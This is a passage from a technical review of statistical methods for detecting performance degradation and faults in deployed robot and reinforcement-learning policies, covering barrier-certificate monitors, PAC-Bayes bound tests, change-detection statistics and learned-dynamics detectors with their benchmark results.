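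The automatic response then made the filter's errors worse. Late in the weather stream, the unmonitored filter had a short burst of large errors. The monitor raised an alarm every 5 to 10 steps during the burst, so the system never left its fast-adapting state. With one forecasting model, the error at the worst step was 12 times as large as without the monitor. With the other two, the filter's errors exceeded the study's limit for divergence in all six runs. Han and Qu traced the divergence to the response's partial reset of the filter's uncertainty estimate. Even on synthetic data with real changes, where the monitor should have helped, the monitored filter adapted more slowly than the unmonitored one for all three seeds.

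Han and Qu recommend that anyone claiming such a guarantee also report how often the deployed code raises alarms on clean data. For a fixed policy, the operator can measure this by replaying the healthy reference episodes through the monitor in their original order. Shuffling them would hide the dependence the check is meant to reveal.

### Which null hypotheses allow dependence

The success monitor and the conformal martingale both rely on Ville's inequality, but they make different assumptions about the data. The success monitor's null hypothesis is that each episode's success probability, given the past episodes, is at least 0.8. Successes and failures may otherwise depend on one another in any way. The conformal martingale assumes that the whole sequence is exchangeable, and correlation between neighbouring episodes is enough to violate that assumption.

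Requiring the success probability to be at least 0.8 at every crossing, given the past, is still a demanding condition. Suppose the robot succeeds in 95% of dry crossings and 60% of wet ones, and one crossing in ten is wet. Its overall success rate is 91.5%, but on a wet afternoon the next crossing's success probability is below 0.8, so the null hypothesis is false. Over 20 wet crossings the evidence against it typically grows about eightfold, and an unlucky afternoon can raise an alarm. The 5% limit on false alarms does not cover this case, because it applies only when the null hypothesis is true.

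The operator can avoid such alarms by recording whether the floor is wet and setting a limit of 0.8 for dry crossings and 0.6 for wet ones. On wet crossings the monitor could use factors of 0.67 after a success and 1.5 after a failure, which have an expected value of 1 at a success probability of 0.6. The factors may change between episodes, as long as they are set before the outcome is known.

Rewards within an episode are harder to test this way because the test needs a lower limit on each reward's mean given all earlier rewards. In HalfCheetah, where rewards hundreds of steps apart are correlated, that mean rises and falls with the earlier rewards, so a limit low enough to always hold may be too low to reveal a moderate loss. Treating each episode as one observation is usually more practical.

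### A monitor for learned barrier certificates

Some quantities come with a suitable null hypothesis at every step. One example is a barrier certificate, a function B of the state that supports a claim of safety. B is never negative, is at least 1 outside a chosen safe region, and has an expected value that does not increase from one step to the next. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a system starting in state x₀ ever leaves the safe region is at most B(x₀). If B(x₀) = 0.05, for example, the system stays safe with probability at least 95%.

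When engineers train B as a neural network, the third condition may fail in some states, or it may stop holding when the robot's dynamics change. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test that condition while the robot runs. After each step they multiply the evidence by

1 + λ × (new value of B − old value of B),

where λ is the size of the bet. If the certificate is valid, the expected change in B is at most zero and the evidence is a test supermartingale, whatever the correlation between steps. The probability of a false alarm in an episode is then at most α.

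The bet depends on recent changes in B and is zero when their weighted sum is negative, so the monitor loses no evidence while B is falling. Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on two simulated systems with invalid certificates. With the adaptive bet, it raised alarms in more than 5% of runs from 80% and 78% of the starting states, compared with 18% and 24% for a simpler rule that bets at every step. With valid certificates and a constant threshold, the adaptive monitor raised alarms in at most 0.9% of runs from any starting state, against a limit of 5%.

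The researchers also monitored π0.5, a vision-language-action policy, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The simulated arm's three tasks were opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a wine bottle on a rack. They left the policy unchanged but introduced six faults in how the arm carried out its commands, with 30 attempts per fault. An attempt was unsafe if the arm moved outside a box around the workspace. An alarm made the robot stop and lock its joints.

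| Fault | Attempts with an alarm | Unsafe, no stop | Unsafe, with stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Commands rotated by 90° | 24 of 30 | 12 | 2 |
| Commands rotated by 137° | 25 of 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Commands rotated by 180° | 25 of 30 | 24 | 5 |
| 90° rotation, small commands ignored | 24 of 30 | 12 | 0 |
| Constant push of 10 N | 15 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant push of 25 N | 24 of 30 | 20 | 7 |

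Stopping at the alarm reduced the share of unsafe attempts from 46.11% to 10.56% across the 180 faulty attempts. In many of the remaining unsafe attempts, the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. Stopping did not increase the number of completed tasks. The policy completed 12 of the faulty attempts without the stop and 10 with it. The researchers fitted a correction to the commands using a few extra attempts for each fault, which raised the share of completed tasks to 56%.

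These results come from a threshold that starts low and rises during the episode, with α = 0.1. This allows earlier alarms but raises the proven limit on false alarms to about 27% per episode. A constant threshold keeps the limit at 10%, but the stop then left 22% of the faulty attempts unsafe. The limit applies to each episode separately, so Cao and colleagues suggest dividing α among the episodes when an operator needs a limit for the whole deployment.

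The guarantee covers only valid certificates, and the researchers trained each of these barriers on 20 fault-free attempts without proving that it was valid. No alarms occurred in 30 fault-free attempts, which is encouraging but still compatible with a true alarm rate of several per cent. The barrier used 134 values from the simulator, including the exact positions of objects, which a physical robot would have to estimate.

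An alarm from this monitor is evidence that the certificate is invalid, but this can happen without any loss of safety or return. In one of the simulated systems with an invalid certificate, 47% of the runs raised an alarm although none left the safe region. A policy can also earn less reward while the certificate remains valid, for instance if worn joints make the robot slower but no less stable. An operator who wants to detect degradation would therefore also need a test on returns or task success.

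## Tests against a performance bound proved before deployment

The sequential risk test of Podkopaev and Ramdas compares new losses with an upper bound computed from reference data. Farid, Veer and Majumdar (2021), in *Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, obtain such a bound from the training data while training the policy. If the policy's average cost in new environments is well above the bound, they conclude that its performance has fallen.

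Each episode has a cost between 0 and 1, and degradation appears as a rise in the expected cost. For a robot that grasps objects, a successful attempt might have a cost of 0 and a failed one a cost of 1. An "environment" means everything outside the robot that varies between episodes, such as the object to be grasped or the wind. The method assumes that the training environments are independent draws from a distribution D and that the new environments are independent draws from a distribution D′, which may be the same as D.

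### The PAC-Bayes bound

A policy's average cost on its training environments is usually lower than its cost on new ones, because training adapts the policy to those particular environments. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") adds a margin to cover the difference. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before using the training data, choose a prior distribution P₀ over the policy's parameters.
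2. Use m training environments to choose a posterior distribution P, which favours policies with low cost.
3. Draw one policy π from P and freeze it.
4. Compute the bound C̄ = C_S + √R, where C_S is the policy's average cost on the training environments and

R = [D₂(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)] / 2m.

D₂ is the Rényi divergence of order 2, which measures how much the posterior differs from the prior. The expected cost on the training distribution, C_D, is at most C̄ with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training environments and the policy.

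With 500 environments and δ = 0.01, the margin √R is 0.14 even if the posterior equals the prior. If training moves the mean of one normally distributed parameter by three standard deviations, D₂ becomes 9 and the margin rises to 0.17. Farid and colleagues therefore choose P to minimise C̄, which balances training cost against the margin. The review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) describes the use of PAC-Bayes bounds in robotics as both certificates and training objectives.

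Earlier PAC-Bayes work on robots bounded the average cost over all the policies in P. An operator would have to run many randomly drawn policies in the new environments to check that bound after deployment. The bound above applies to the single policy the robot uses.

### From a breach to an alarm

After deployment, the monitor records the average cost C_S′ over n new environments and computes the excess over the bound,

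τ = max(C_S′ − C̄, 0).

The null hypothesis is that the expected cost is no higher in the new environments than on the training distribution. The p-value then satisfies

p ≤ exp(−2nτ²)

whenever the PAC-Bayes bound holds. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average of independent values between 0 and 1 exceeds its expectation by a given amount. If the bound holds and the null hypothesis is true, the expected new cost is at most C̄, so an average that exceeds C̄ by τ exceeds its own expectation by at least τ.

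Suppose the bound is 0.10, the significance level is 5% and half of the new trials fail. Then τ = 0.4, and the limit on the p-value is exp(−0.32n). This is 0.056 after nine trials and 0.041 after ten, so the test takes ten trials to raise the alarm.

The second version of the test gives a lower limit on the increase in expected cost:

ΔC = C_S′ − C̄ − √(ln(1/δ′) / 2n).

The true increase is at least ΔC with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′, and the test raises an alarm when ΔC is positive. With δ = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.04, the example needs 11 trials instead of 10. The two versions are the same rule if δ′ equals the significance level α. The p-value version needs one fewer trial here because it allows 5% for chance in the new data and 1% for a failure of the bound, so its total limit on false alarms is 6% rather than 5%.

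Both versions measure the excess over the bound rather than over the policy's true cost, so a loose bound can hide a moderate loss. The number of trials needed under the p-value rule at 5% is:

| Average cost in new environments | Bound of 0.05 | Bound of 0.10 | Bound of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 150 | 600 | No alarm |
| 0.20 | 67 | 150 | No alarm |
| 0.30 | 24 | 38 | 150 |
| 0.50 | 8 | 10 | 17 |

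If a policy fails in 3% of attempts and its bound is 10%, its failure rate can triple without exceeding the bound, so the test has nothing to detect. Hoeffding's inequality adds to the delay because it allows for any distribution of costs between 0 and 1. When every cost is 0 or 1, an exact binomial calculation would already reject a failure rate of 10% after three failures in six trials.

The trial counts also assume that the observed average equals the true one. If the true failure rate is 0.5, ten trials produce the five failures needed for an alarm only 62% of the time.

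### Worse, not worse or unknown

The absence of an alarm can mean that the policy is performing well or that the data are too few to tell. In an extended version of the paper, written with Pachisia, Farid and colleagues separate these cases by adding a test in the opposite direction. It uses a lower bound on the training cost, C_S − √R, and takes as its null hypothesis that the new expected cost is higher. The detector then returns one of three answers:

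- **Worse**, if the new average is far enough above the upper bound.
- **Not worse**, if it is far enough below the lower bound.
- **Unknown**, in all other cases.

The first two conditions cannot both hold, because the upper bound is never below the lower one.

The detector will rarely return "not worse" for a good policy, because the policy's cost can hardly fall any further. The extended version estimates an expected cost of 0.149 for the drone described below, and a valid lower bound cannot exceed that value. With δ′ = 0.04, the allowance for chance is 0.40 after ten trials, so the detector returns "unknown" even if all ten flights are flawless. Reaching "not worse" would take at least 73 flawless flights. With a different cost function that gave the drone higher initial costs, the detector returned "not worse" for over 95% of test sets in environments where the expected cost was 0.6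 lower.

The extended version also limits the false-negative rate, the probability of returning "not worse" when the cost has risen. It does not limit how long the test can keep returning "unknown" for a degraded policy, which matters more to someone waiting for an alarm.

### Mugs, bowls and a drone in the wind

In the grasping experiment, Farid and colleagues trained a simulated arm to lift mugs from a table using a depth image from an overhead camera. They used 500 training mugs of varied shapes and sizes, and they report a bound of 0.10 at δ = 0.01. The printed formula cannot produce this figure, since its margin alone is at least 0.14. They may instead have used a tighter inequality from an intermediate step of the proof, which would allow 0.10 if the policy failed on no more than about 3% of the training mugs.

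They first spread the mugs over progressively larger squares, with sides from 10 cm to 60 cm. Over 20 test sets of ten mugs for each square, the evidence of a higher cost increased as the policy's performance worsened. They then replaced the mugs with bowls. With test sets of only five objects, both versions of the test raised an alarm for the bowls and neither did for mugs from the training distribution. Such fast detection reflects a severe loss, since with a bound of 0.10, an alarm after five trials requires at least four failures.

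The drone experiment tested smaller losses. The policy received a depth image and selected one of several prerecorded manoeuvres to fly past cylindrical obstacles. The cost ranged from 1 for a collision to 0 if the drone stayed at least 30 cm from every obstacle. Training used 10,000 simulated environments for the prior and another 10,000 for the posterior, which gave a bound of 0.222. If the estimated expected cost of 0.149 refers to the same policy, the expected cost could rise by almost half before reaching the bound.

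They compared their tests with two detectors that use only the policy network's output. One uses the maximum softmax probability, the probability the network assigns to its preferred manoeuvre. The other, MaxLogit, uses the largest score before the network converts scores into probabilities. They set both thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on the training environments, but both detectors' false-positive rates exceeded 5% on new environments from the same distribution.

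The detectors differed most clearly when the change was harmless. With four randomly placed obstacles instead of nine, the drone's expected cost was 0.02 lower than in training. In the first version of the paper, the softmax detector flagged 95.7% of these test sets and MaxLogit flagged 50.9%, compared with 0.1% for the cost-based tests. This is strong evidence that a change in the network's confidence can be a poor sign of degradation. But the comparison is somewhat uneven because only the cost-based tests observe the outcome of each flight. They also missed many moderate losses, as expected given the gap between the bound and the true cost.

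In flights with a real drone, both versions of the test missed a large performance loss. After ten flights through narrower gaps, the upper bound on the p-value was 0.19 and ΔC was −0.11, so neither version raised an alarm at the 5% level. These figures imply an average cost of about 0.51, more than three times the estimated training cost. At that average, it would have taken about 18 flights to raise an alarm.

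The researchers also used a fan to create winds of up to about 5 m/s, and the evidence of degradation grew with wind speed. Wind does not appear in a depth image, so a detector that uses only the network's output has no direct evidence of it. Flights without wind triggered no alarm, which suggests that moving from simulation to hardware did not by itself cause a large loss of performance.

### What the guarantee covers

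The test limits the probability of a false alarm to δ + δ′ over random draws of the training environments, the policy and a batch of n new environments, with n fixed in advance. This limit assumes no particular distribution of costs and, unlike results based on the central limit theorem, holds for small n. Farid and colleagues write that a positive ΔC supports the claim of a higher cost with confidence 1 − δ − δ′, which readers could easily misinterpret to mean that a particular alarm has at most a δ + δ′ probability of being false.

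The probability that an alarm is false also depends on how common degradation is. Suppose one batch in 100 comes from a degraded robot, and the test detects 62% of these and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. About 89% of its alarms are then false. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1% instead, about 14% would be false.

The part of the limit that comes from new data carries a new risk of error with each batch, while the PAC-Bayes bound either holds or fails for the whole life of the policy. If the bound fails, all later batches share the same error.

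The theorem limits the probability of a false alarm in a single batch. With δ′ = 0.04, the proved limit on the probability of at least one false alarm in 20 independent batches is about 56%, even if the bound holds. The actual probability can be much lower because Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. In the example with a bound of 0.10, an alarm needs at least five failures in ten trials. At a true failure rate of 0.10, the probability of this is only 0.16% per batch, or about 3% over 20 batches. A proved 5% limit over 20 batches requires a stricter level for each batch, which raises the number of trials needed in the example from ten to 19.

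Farid and colleagues leave continuous checking to future work, but existing methods allow it. Podkopaev and Ramdas note in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that their test can use a fixed limit on the risk. An operator could set that limit to C̄ and compare it with a confidence sequence for the new costs.

Farid and colleagues criticise earlier tests for reinforcement learning, including Greenberg and Mannor's, for providing no statistical guarantees on detection. The criticism is fair if a guarantee means a proved limit on false alarms that holds for any sample size. However, Greenberg and Mannor's calibration kept the measured false alarm rate close to 5% over thousands of overlapping checks, a setting the PAC-Bayes theorem does not cover. Both approaches assume independent episodes, and neither guarantees that it will detect a given loss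 within a given time.

The calibrated test is probably the better choice for an operator with many reference episodes, because it can detect losses that stay below a PAC-Bayes bound. The proved bound is more attractive when failures are severe, trials are few and the training environments are the only record of normal performance.

### Bounds from separate test episodes

An operator can also prove a bound after training by running the frozen policy in fresh environments. This avoids the margin that PAC-Bayes adds for reusing the training data. Suppose a policy fails in 15 of 500 environments and δ = 0.01. If these were its training environments, the formula above would give a bound of at least 0.17. If they were fresh, Hoeffding's inequality would give 0.098, and the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities, would give about 0.05. The PAC-Bayes bound is therefore useful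 mainly when environments are too scarce to set some aside.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies the Clopper–Pearson method to policies that a vendor supplies without revealing their internal workings. An episode counts as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget, so a policy cannot appear safe by ending episodes early. The evaluator repeats the trials at different levels of sensor and actuator noise and certifies the policy only at noise levels where the upper bound on its failure probability is below a chosen limit. For example, certifying a limit of 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 episodes without a failure. The bound is meant for deciding whether to accept a policy, but it could also replace C̄ in a test after deployment. The operator would then also know from the certified noise levels which conditions the bound covers.

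Results on other certificates suggest that small breaches will be hard to detect. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) calibrates robot policies to abstain from risky actions, with a limit of 0.05 on the violation rate. The limit held under four kinds of shift, but the median violation rate rose to 0.087 when the parameter σ moved to 0.25, outside its calibrated range. At that rate, the p-value rule above would need about 1,100 trials to raise an alarm. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies prediction systems that may decline to answer. Its monitoring detected only 11.3% of shifts that changed the relation between inputs and outcomes by 2.5% within 2,000 probes.

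## Tests on state transitions and actions

Most of the tests described so far need a reward, a cost or a success label for every episode. These signals can arrive late or go unrecorded, and they may be too noisy to reveal a small loss. If wear lowers the warehouse robot's mean return by 0.2 standard deviations, the formula log(γ)/D gives a detection delay of about 345 crossings for an average run length of 1,000. A test on the robot's movements may detect the same wear much sooner, because each crossing supplies 1,000 state transitions. However, a change in movement does not necessarily lower the return.

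### Likelihood ratios for known transition kernels

Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, start with the case in which the engineer knows the transition kernel before the change, P₀, and after it, P₁. The probability of a trajectory is a product of two kinds of factor: the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each next state. A fixed policy contributes the same factors before and after the change, so they cancel in the likelihood ratio. Each step then adds

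zₜ = log( P₁(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) / P₀(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) )

to the evidence, where s is the state and a the action, and Page's recursion accumulates these values as before. The threshold log γ still guarantees an average run length of at least γ, even though successive states are correlated, because exp(zₜ) has an expected value of 1 given the past when nothing has changed.

When false alarms are rare, the worst-case mean delay is about log(γ)/I_π, where I_π is the average of z per step after the change. I_π is also the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two kernels, weighted by how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, so the delay depends on the policy as well as on the fault.

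Suppose each step changes the robot's speed by the knee command times the knee's health, plus normal noise. Suppose also that a typical command equals one standard deviation of that noise. A fall in health from 1 to 0.9 then shifts the mean by 0.1 standard deviations, so I_π = 0.005. With an average run length of a million steps, or 1,000 crossings, the delay is about 2,800 steps, or less than three crossings. A policy that used commands half as large would provide a quarter of the information and need 11 crossings. If the policy never used the knee, its trajectories would contain no evidence of the wear.

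Banerjee and colleagues computed I_π for a simulated warehouse with room for 20 items, in which demand switched from a Poisson distribution with mean 2 to a uniform one. Under the ordering policy that was optimal before the switch, I_π was 2.56. The policy that maximizes I_π would have given 8.45 and a delay less than a third as long, but choosing actions to reveal a change is no longer passive monitoring. When the penalty for each unit of unmet demand rose from 200 to 300, I_π rose to 3.24, probably because the optimal policy then kept more stock. When stock runs out, the recorded level is zero however large the demand was, so records from a warehouse with more stock contain more information about demand.

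Engineers seldom know P₁. Banerjee and colleagues suggest a generalized likelihood ratio test for a family of possible changes, such as all knee health values below 0.95. The test takes the largest sum of z over the family. Taking the maximum raises the statistic even in normal operation, so log γ is no longer a safe threshold. They report no results for this test.

An error in P₀ can be worse. Suppose the simulator uses a health of 1, but friction gives the healthy robot an effective value of 0.94. This is closer to the worn value of 0.9 than to 1, so z is positive on average and the sum climbs steadily. In the example above, the test would raise a false alarm within about ten crossings.

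### Whether rewards add information

Banerjee and colleagues argue that rewards are useful for detection only if the reward function changes and the transitions do not. In their model the reward is a fixed function of the state and action, so it adds no information about the transitions once both are recorded. More generally, the data-processing inequality from information theory implies that no summary of the data, such as the return, can separate two distributions better than the full data can.

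The argument is correct when the transition kernels are known and the records are complete, but either condition rarely holds for a deployed robot. If the reward depends on true forward speed and the log omits that speed, the reward adds information. A reward test also needs no model of the transitions, which is why Banerjee et al. ran CUSUM on daily income in their later warehouse study.

I_π includes every difference between the kernels, even those that don't affect the return, while a test on rewards ignores changes that don't affect rewards. The likelihood ratio is probably the better choice for an operator who has an accurate simulator and a particular fault in mind. Otherwise, a reward test is the better default whenever rewards are available in time.

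### A kernel test for unknown dynamics

If a fixed policy uses only the current state, the states form a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one. In *Change Detection of Markov Kernels with Unknown Pre and Post Change Kernel*, Chen, Tang and Gupta (2022) test for a change in the chain's transition probabilities, or kernel, without knowing the kernel before or after the change. Instead, they compare recent pairs of successive states with pairs from a reference record.

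A test on single states can miss a change in the transitions. For example, a machine with two states might stay in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step until a fault lowers this to 0.1. The machine still spends half its time in each state, so the distribution of single states does not change. A test on pairs of consecutive states can detect the fault, because the share of pairs in which the state stays the same drops from 90% to 10%.

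The comparison uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It requires a similarity function k(x, y), which equals 1 for identical pairs and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart. (Statisticians also call this function a kernel, but it has nothing to do with the transition kernel.) If X and X′ are independent draws from the reference distribution and Y and Y′ from the current one, then

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)].

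With a Gaussian similarity function, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are equal. At each step, the detector does the following:

1. Estimate the MMD between the latest r pairs and m reference pairs.
2. Subtract an offset, because an estimate from finite samples is positive even when nothing has changed.
3. Add the result to a CUSUM and raise an alarm if the sum reaches b.

In theory, the offset should be slightly more than √((1 + 2Σ)/m) + √((1 + 2Σ)/r), where Σ measures the dependence between observations and is zero if they are independent. With r = 100 and m = 10,000, this is 0.11 for Σ = 0 and 0.50 for Σ = 10. Since the MMD cannot exceed 1.41, the test would detect only large changes when serial correlation is strong.

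The guarantees assume that both chains are uniformly ergodic: from any state, there is at least some fixed positive probability that the chain's state a fixed number of steps later doesn't depend on the present one. Chen and colleagues show that a stable linear system with bounded noise can satisfy this condition, so it may hold for a pump controller that keeps pressure near a set point. It fails for a robot whose recorded state includes the total distance travelled, because that distance never returns to earlier values.

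Under this assumption, they prove that the average run length grows exponentially with b, while the delay grows only linearly. The bounds are far too loose for choosing b in practice. With a buffer of 50 pairs and a margin of 0.05 above the theoretical offset, guaranteeing an average run length of 1,000 steps requires a b of about 400,000. Since the sum can grow by at most 1.41 per step, no alarm could occur in the first 280,000 steps at that b.

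Chen and colleagues instead adjusted the offset by hand until every increment was negative in normal operation. They then simulated a system with four state variables and, at step 1,000, either doubled the variance of its noise or shifted the noise's mean. The sum began to rise soon after each change. They give no average delays or false-alarm rates, so the experiment shows only that the method can work. Resampling whole reference episodes, as in BFAR, would be a sounder way to choose b for an episodic task.

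### Learned dynamics models and prediction errors

Engineers can also learn the transition kernel from reference data, often by training an ensemble of neural networks that each predict a probability distribution for the next state. MBCD, which Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva introduced in 2021 for agents that keep learning, uses the likelihoods from such ensembles in a CUSUM-type test. With learned densities, however, exp(zₜ) may average more than 1 in normal operation. The threshold log γ then loses its guarantee, and the operator has to calibrate the test on healthy episodes held out from training.

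Many detectors don't model the changed environment and measure only the learned model's prediction error. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) trains five recurrent networks to predict the next observation from the earlier ones. Each network draws eight predictions, and the anomaly score is the average absolute difference between these 40 predictions and the actual observation. A CUSUM adds up the scores, with an allowance of 0.0018 and a threshold of 0.01 that were not calibrated to a target false-alarm rate.

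Danesh and Fern's benchmark, one of the first for this problem, had seven simulated tasks and eight kinds of fault. Four corrupted the sensors, and four altered the dynamics, for example through wind or weaker motors. Each task had 10,000 normal trajectories for training and 1,000 test trajectories for each kind of fault. The faults lowered performance. In HalfCheetah, for example, the mean return fell from 2,821 to between 1,947 and 2,151. The benchmark excluded faults that made the policy fail at once, since those are easy to detect.

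Danesh and Fern measured accuracy by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal step, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across the seven tasks, the recurrent detector's AUROC for altered dynamics was between 0.78 and 0.87. Its average delay was 3 to 7 steps, but it raised alarms on 7% to 17% of normal steps. For sensor faults in CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the delay was 5.1 steps and the false-alarm rate was 17%. Random alarms at that rate would take about six steps to appear, so the short delay is weak evidence of detection. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the detector would raise about 100 false alarms each time the warehouse robot made a crossing. Danesh and Fern call for reducing false alarms by orders of magnitude.

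In 2023 Haider and colleagues proposed the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which also uses the action to predict the next state. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) computes its score by drawing several predictions from each network and taking the smallest squared distance from any prediction to the actual next state. A transition therefore gets a high score only if none of the predictions came close, so the detector tolerates ordinary randomness.

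The alarm threshold used for PEDM is the highest score in a held-out set of healthy transitions. This does not guarantee a false-alarm rate when the data are correlated. Even if all the scores were exchangeable, a healthy 1,000-step crossing would have a 25% chance (1,000/4,000) of raising at least one false alarm with a threshold set from 3,000 held-out transitions.

*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that offers a guarantee by learning a generative model of the transitions and applying conformal prediction to the model's errors. Conformal guarantees usually require exchangeable data, but successive transitions of one robot are not exchangeable.

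### Faults that appear only over several steps

Dust on a camera lens distorts many successive images in the same way. Each image may look no worse than one with ordinary random noise, so a detector that scores each step separately can miss the fault. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, built a benchmark around this problem. ("Out-of-distribution" means unlike the training data.)

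Nasvytis and colleagues trained each policy in an environment with noise that was independent from step to step. At a random moment in a test episode, the noise became autoregressive, so that each value depended on the value one or two steps earlier. They state that the magnitude of the noise stayed the same. At a correlation of 0.95, keeping it the same requires shrinking the fresh noise added at each step, since the total variance would otherwise rise about tenfold. They added the noise either to the observations or to the state, and adding it to the state alters the dynamics.

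PEDM's average AUROC was 0.59 for observation noise and 0.57 for state noise, both close to chance. The one clear exception was Reacher, a task in which a two-jointed arm moves to a target, where PEDM reached 0.81 to 0.87 for observation noise that depended on the previous step.

Nasvytis and colleagues' detector, DEXTER, takes the last ten values of each state variable and computes several hundred features, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between neighbouring values. An isolation forest then scores each variable's features by how unusual they are. It divides the data repeatedly at random points, and unusual cases tend to end up alone after only a few divisions. DEXTER averages these scores over all variables. DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 17 of 18 settings with noisy observations and in 11 of 12 with noisy states.

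DEXTER+C turns scores into alarms by running a CUSUM, without an allowance, on the difference between each score and the average score in healthy episodes. Its designers set the threshold from the highest sum in each held-out healthy episode, aiming for a false alarm in 1% of episodes. The published procedure computes those sums without a floor at zero, but the deployed CUSUM has one, so its sum is never lower and is often higher. If the scores varied independently around their healthy average, about 2% of healthy episodes would raise an alarm. Over 50 episodes, the probability of at least one false alarm would rise from 39% to 64%. Including the floor during calibration would remove this error.

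Nasvytis and colleagues gave PEDM the same kind of CUSUM and compared the two on their new faults and on Haider and colleagues' older ones. An episode without an alarm counts as roughly 200 steps. Some of the results were:

| Task and fault | AUROC, PEDM | AUROC, DEXTER | Steps to alarm, PEDM+C | Steps to alarm, DEXTER+C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, medium observation noise, one-step correlation | 0.60 | 0.89 | 133.0 | 13.1 |
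| CartPole, minor action noise | 0.66 | 0.75 | 76.3 | 42.1 |
| CartPole, severe action noise | 0.98 | 0.55 | 1.7 | 69.4 |
| Reacher, severe constant error in actions | 0.98 | 0.66 | 192.3 | 65.6 |

PEDM was much better at detecting severe faults in CartPole, where a single transition is enough to detect them. In the Reacher example, it ranked faulty steps above normal ones almost perfectly but seldom raised an alarm in time. AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold, so a high AUROC does not mean that a deployed detector will work. The comparison also omits the false-alarm rates that the detectors actually achieved, which makes the detection times hard to interpret.

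It also leaves out how the new correlation affects the policy's return. The labels "light", "medium" and "strong" refer to noise that lowers the reward by about 1%, 25% and 50% relative to a noise-free environment, but that noise was already present before the change. The benchmark therefore tests detection of change rather than degradation.

### Two features instead of hundreds

DEEDEE keeps DEXTER's ten-step windows and isolation forests but uses only two features for each state variable. One is the average of the window. The other is, up to a constant factor,

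exp(−d/σ²),

where d is the sum of squared differences between the latest value and the other nine. It is close to 1 when the variable has barely moved and close to 0 after a jump. Aljaafari and colleagues chose σ using 100 validation episodes. Training on 45 episodes took about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER.

On the correlated-noise faults in CartPole and Reacher, DEEDEE had a mean AUROC of 0.86 for noisy observations and 0.79 for noisy states, compared with 0.81 and 0.70 for DEXTER. The paper claims that DEEDEE outperformed PEDM in all these settings, but its table shows PEDM ahead in one, with 0.87 to DEEDEE's 0.82. On four of five severe faults in Reacher, PEDM scored at least 0.95 and DEEDEE at most 0.72.

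Aljaafari and colleagues do not explain why the detector works on correlated noise when neither feature measures correlation. It probably works because correlated noise makes the window average vary more. Independent noise largely cancels over ten steps, so the standard deviation of the average is 0.32 times that of the noise. When neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.95, it is 0.92 times that of the noise. The change to correlated noise therefore makes the average vary about three times as widely, which an isolation forest can detect.

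DEEDEE has a CUSUM version that works like DEXTER+C, but the published comparisons use AUROC. They support replacing DEXTER's score with DEEDEE's to reduce computation, but they do not measure DEEDEE's detection delay at a given false-alarm rate.

### Edit distances between trajectories

Lee and Shim compare whole sequences of states instead of short windows. They turn each state into a symbol, such as the warehouse zone the robot is in. They then compute the Levenshtein distance between two sequences, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. If the robot normally passes through zones A, B, C, D, E and now takes A, B, F, D, E, the distance is 1. Dividing this distance by the sequences' combined length of ten and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity of 0.9.

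The Damerau–Levenshtein distance counts a swap of two neighbouring symbols as one operation, instead of two as in the Levenshtein distance. Dynamic time warping stretches or compresses parts of a sequence before comparing them, so it can match a slow crossing to a fast one. It also works on numbers without converting them to symbols.

The approach needs no rewards and no model of the environment. Lee and Shim report that it distinguished drifted from undrifted simulations at several levels of randomness. However, the distance alone does not determine an alarm threshold. To set one, an operator could compute each new crossing's average distance from the reference crossings, do the same for held-out healthy crossings, and calibrate a test on these values by resampling. Each new crossing should count as one observation, regardless of the number of reference crossings, because all of its distances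 are computed from the same new sequence.

Computation may also be a constraint. The standard method fills a table with one cell for every pair of positions, so comparing two 1,000-step crossings takes a million cells. The distance is also only loosely related to performance, since a harmless detour through ten zones increases it more than a fall recorded as a single substitution.

The same measures can compare sequences of actions. When the policy is fixed, the pattern of actions can change only if the observations change. Actions are therefore a compact summary of what the policy responds to, but comparing them misses any change that does not affect the policy's behavior.

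### Rankings and alarms in OOD-RL-Bench

Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors with one frozen policy for LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights of up to 500 steps. They used 20 test flights for each of nine kinds of fault, and each fault began at step 166.

Mittag and colleagues also addressed a weakness in earlier comparisons. Many anomaly scores rise during a normal episode, so steps after a fault would score higher than earlier ones even without the fault. When they labelled the later part of normal flights as faulty, six of the eight detectors had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.81. They therefore compared each faulty flight with a normal flight at the same time steps, which reduced one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54.

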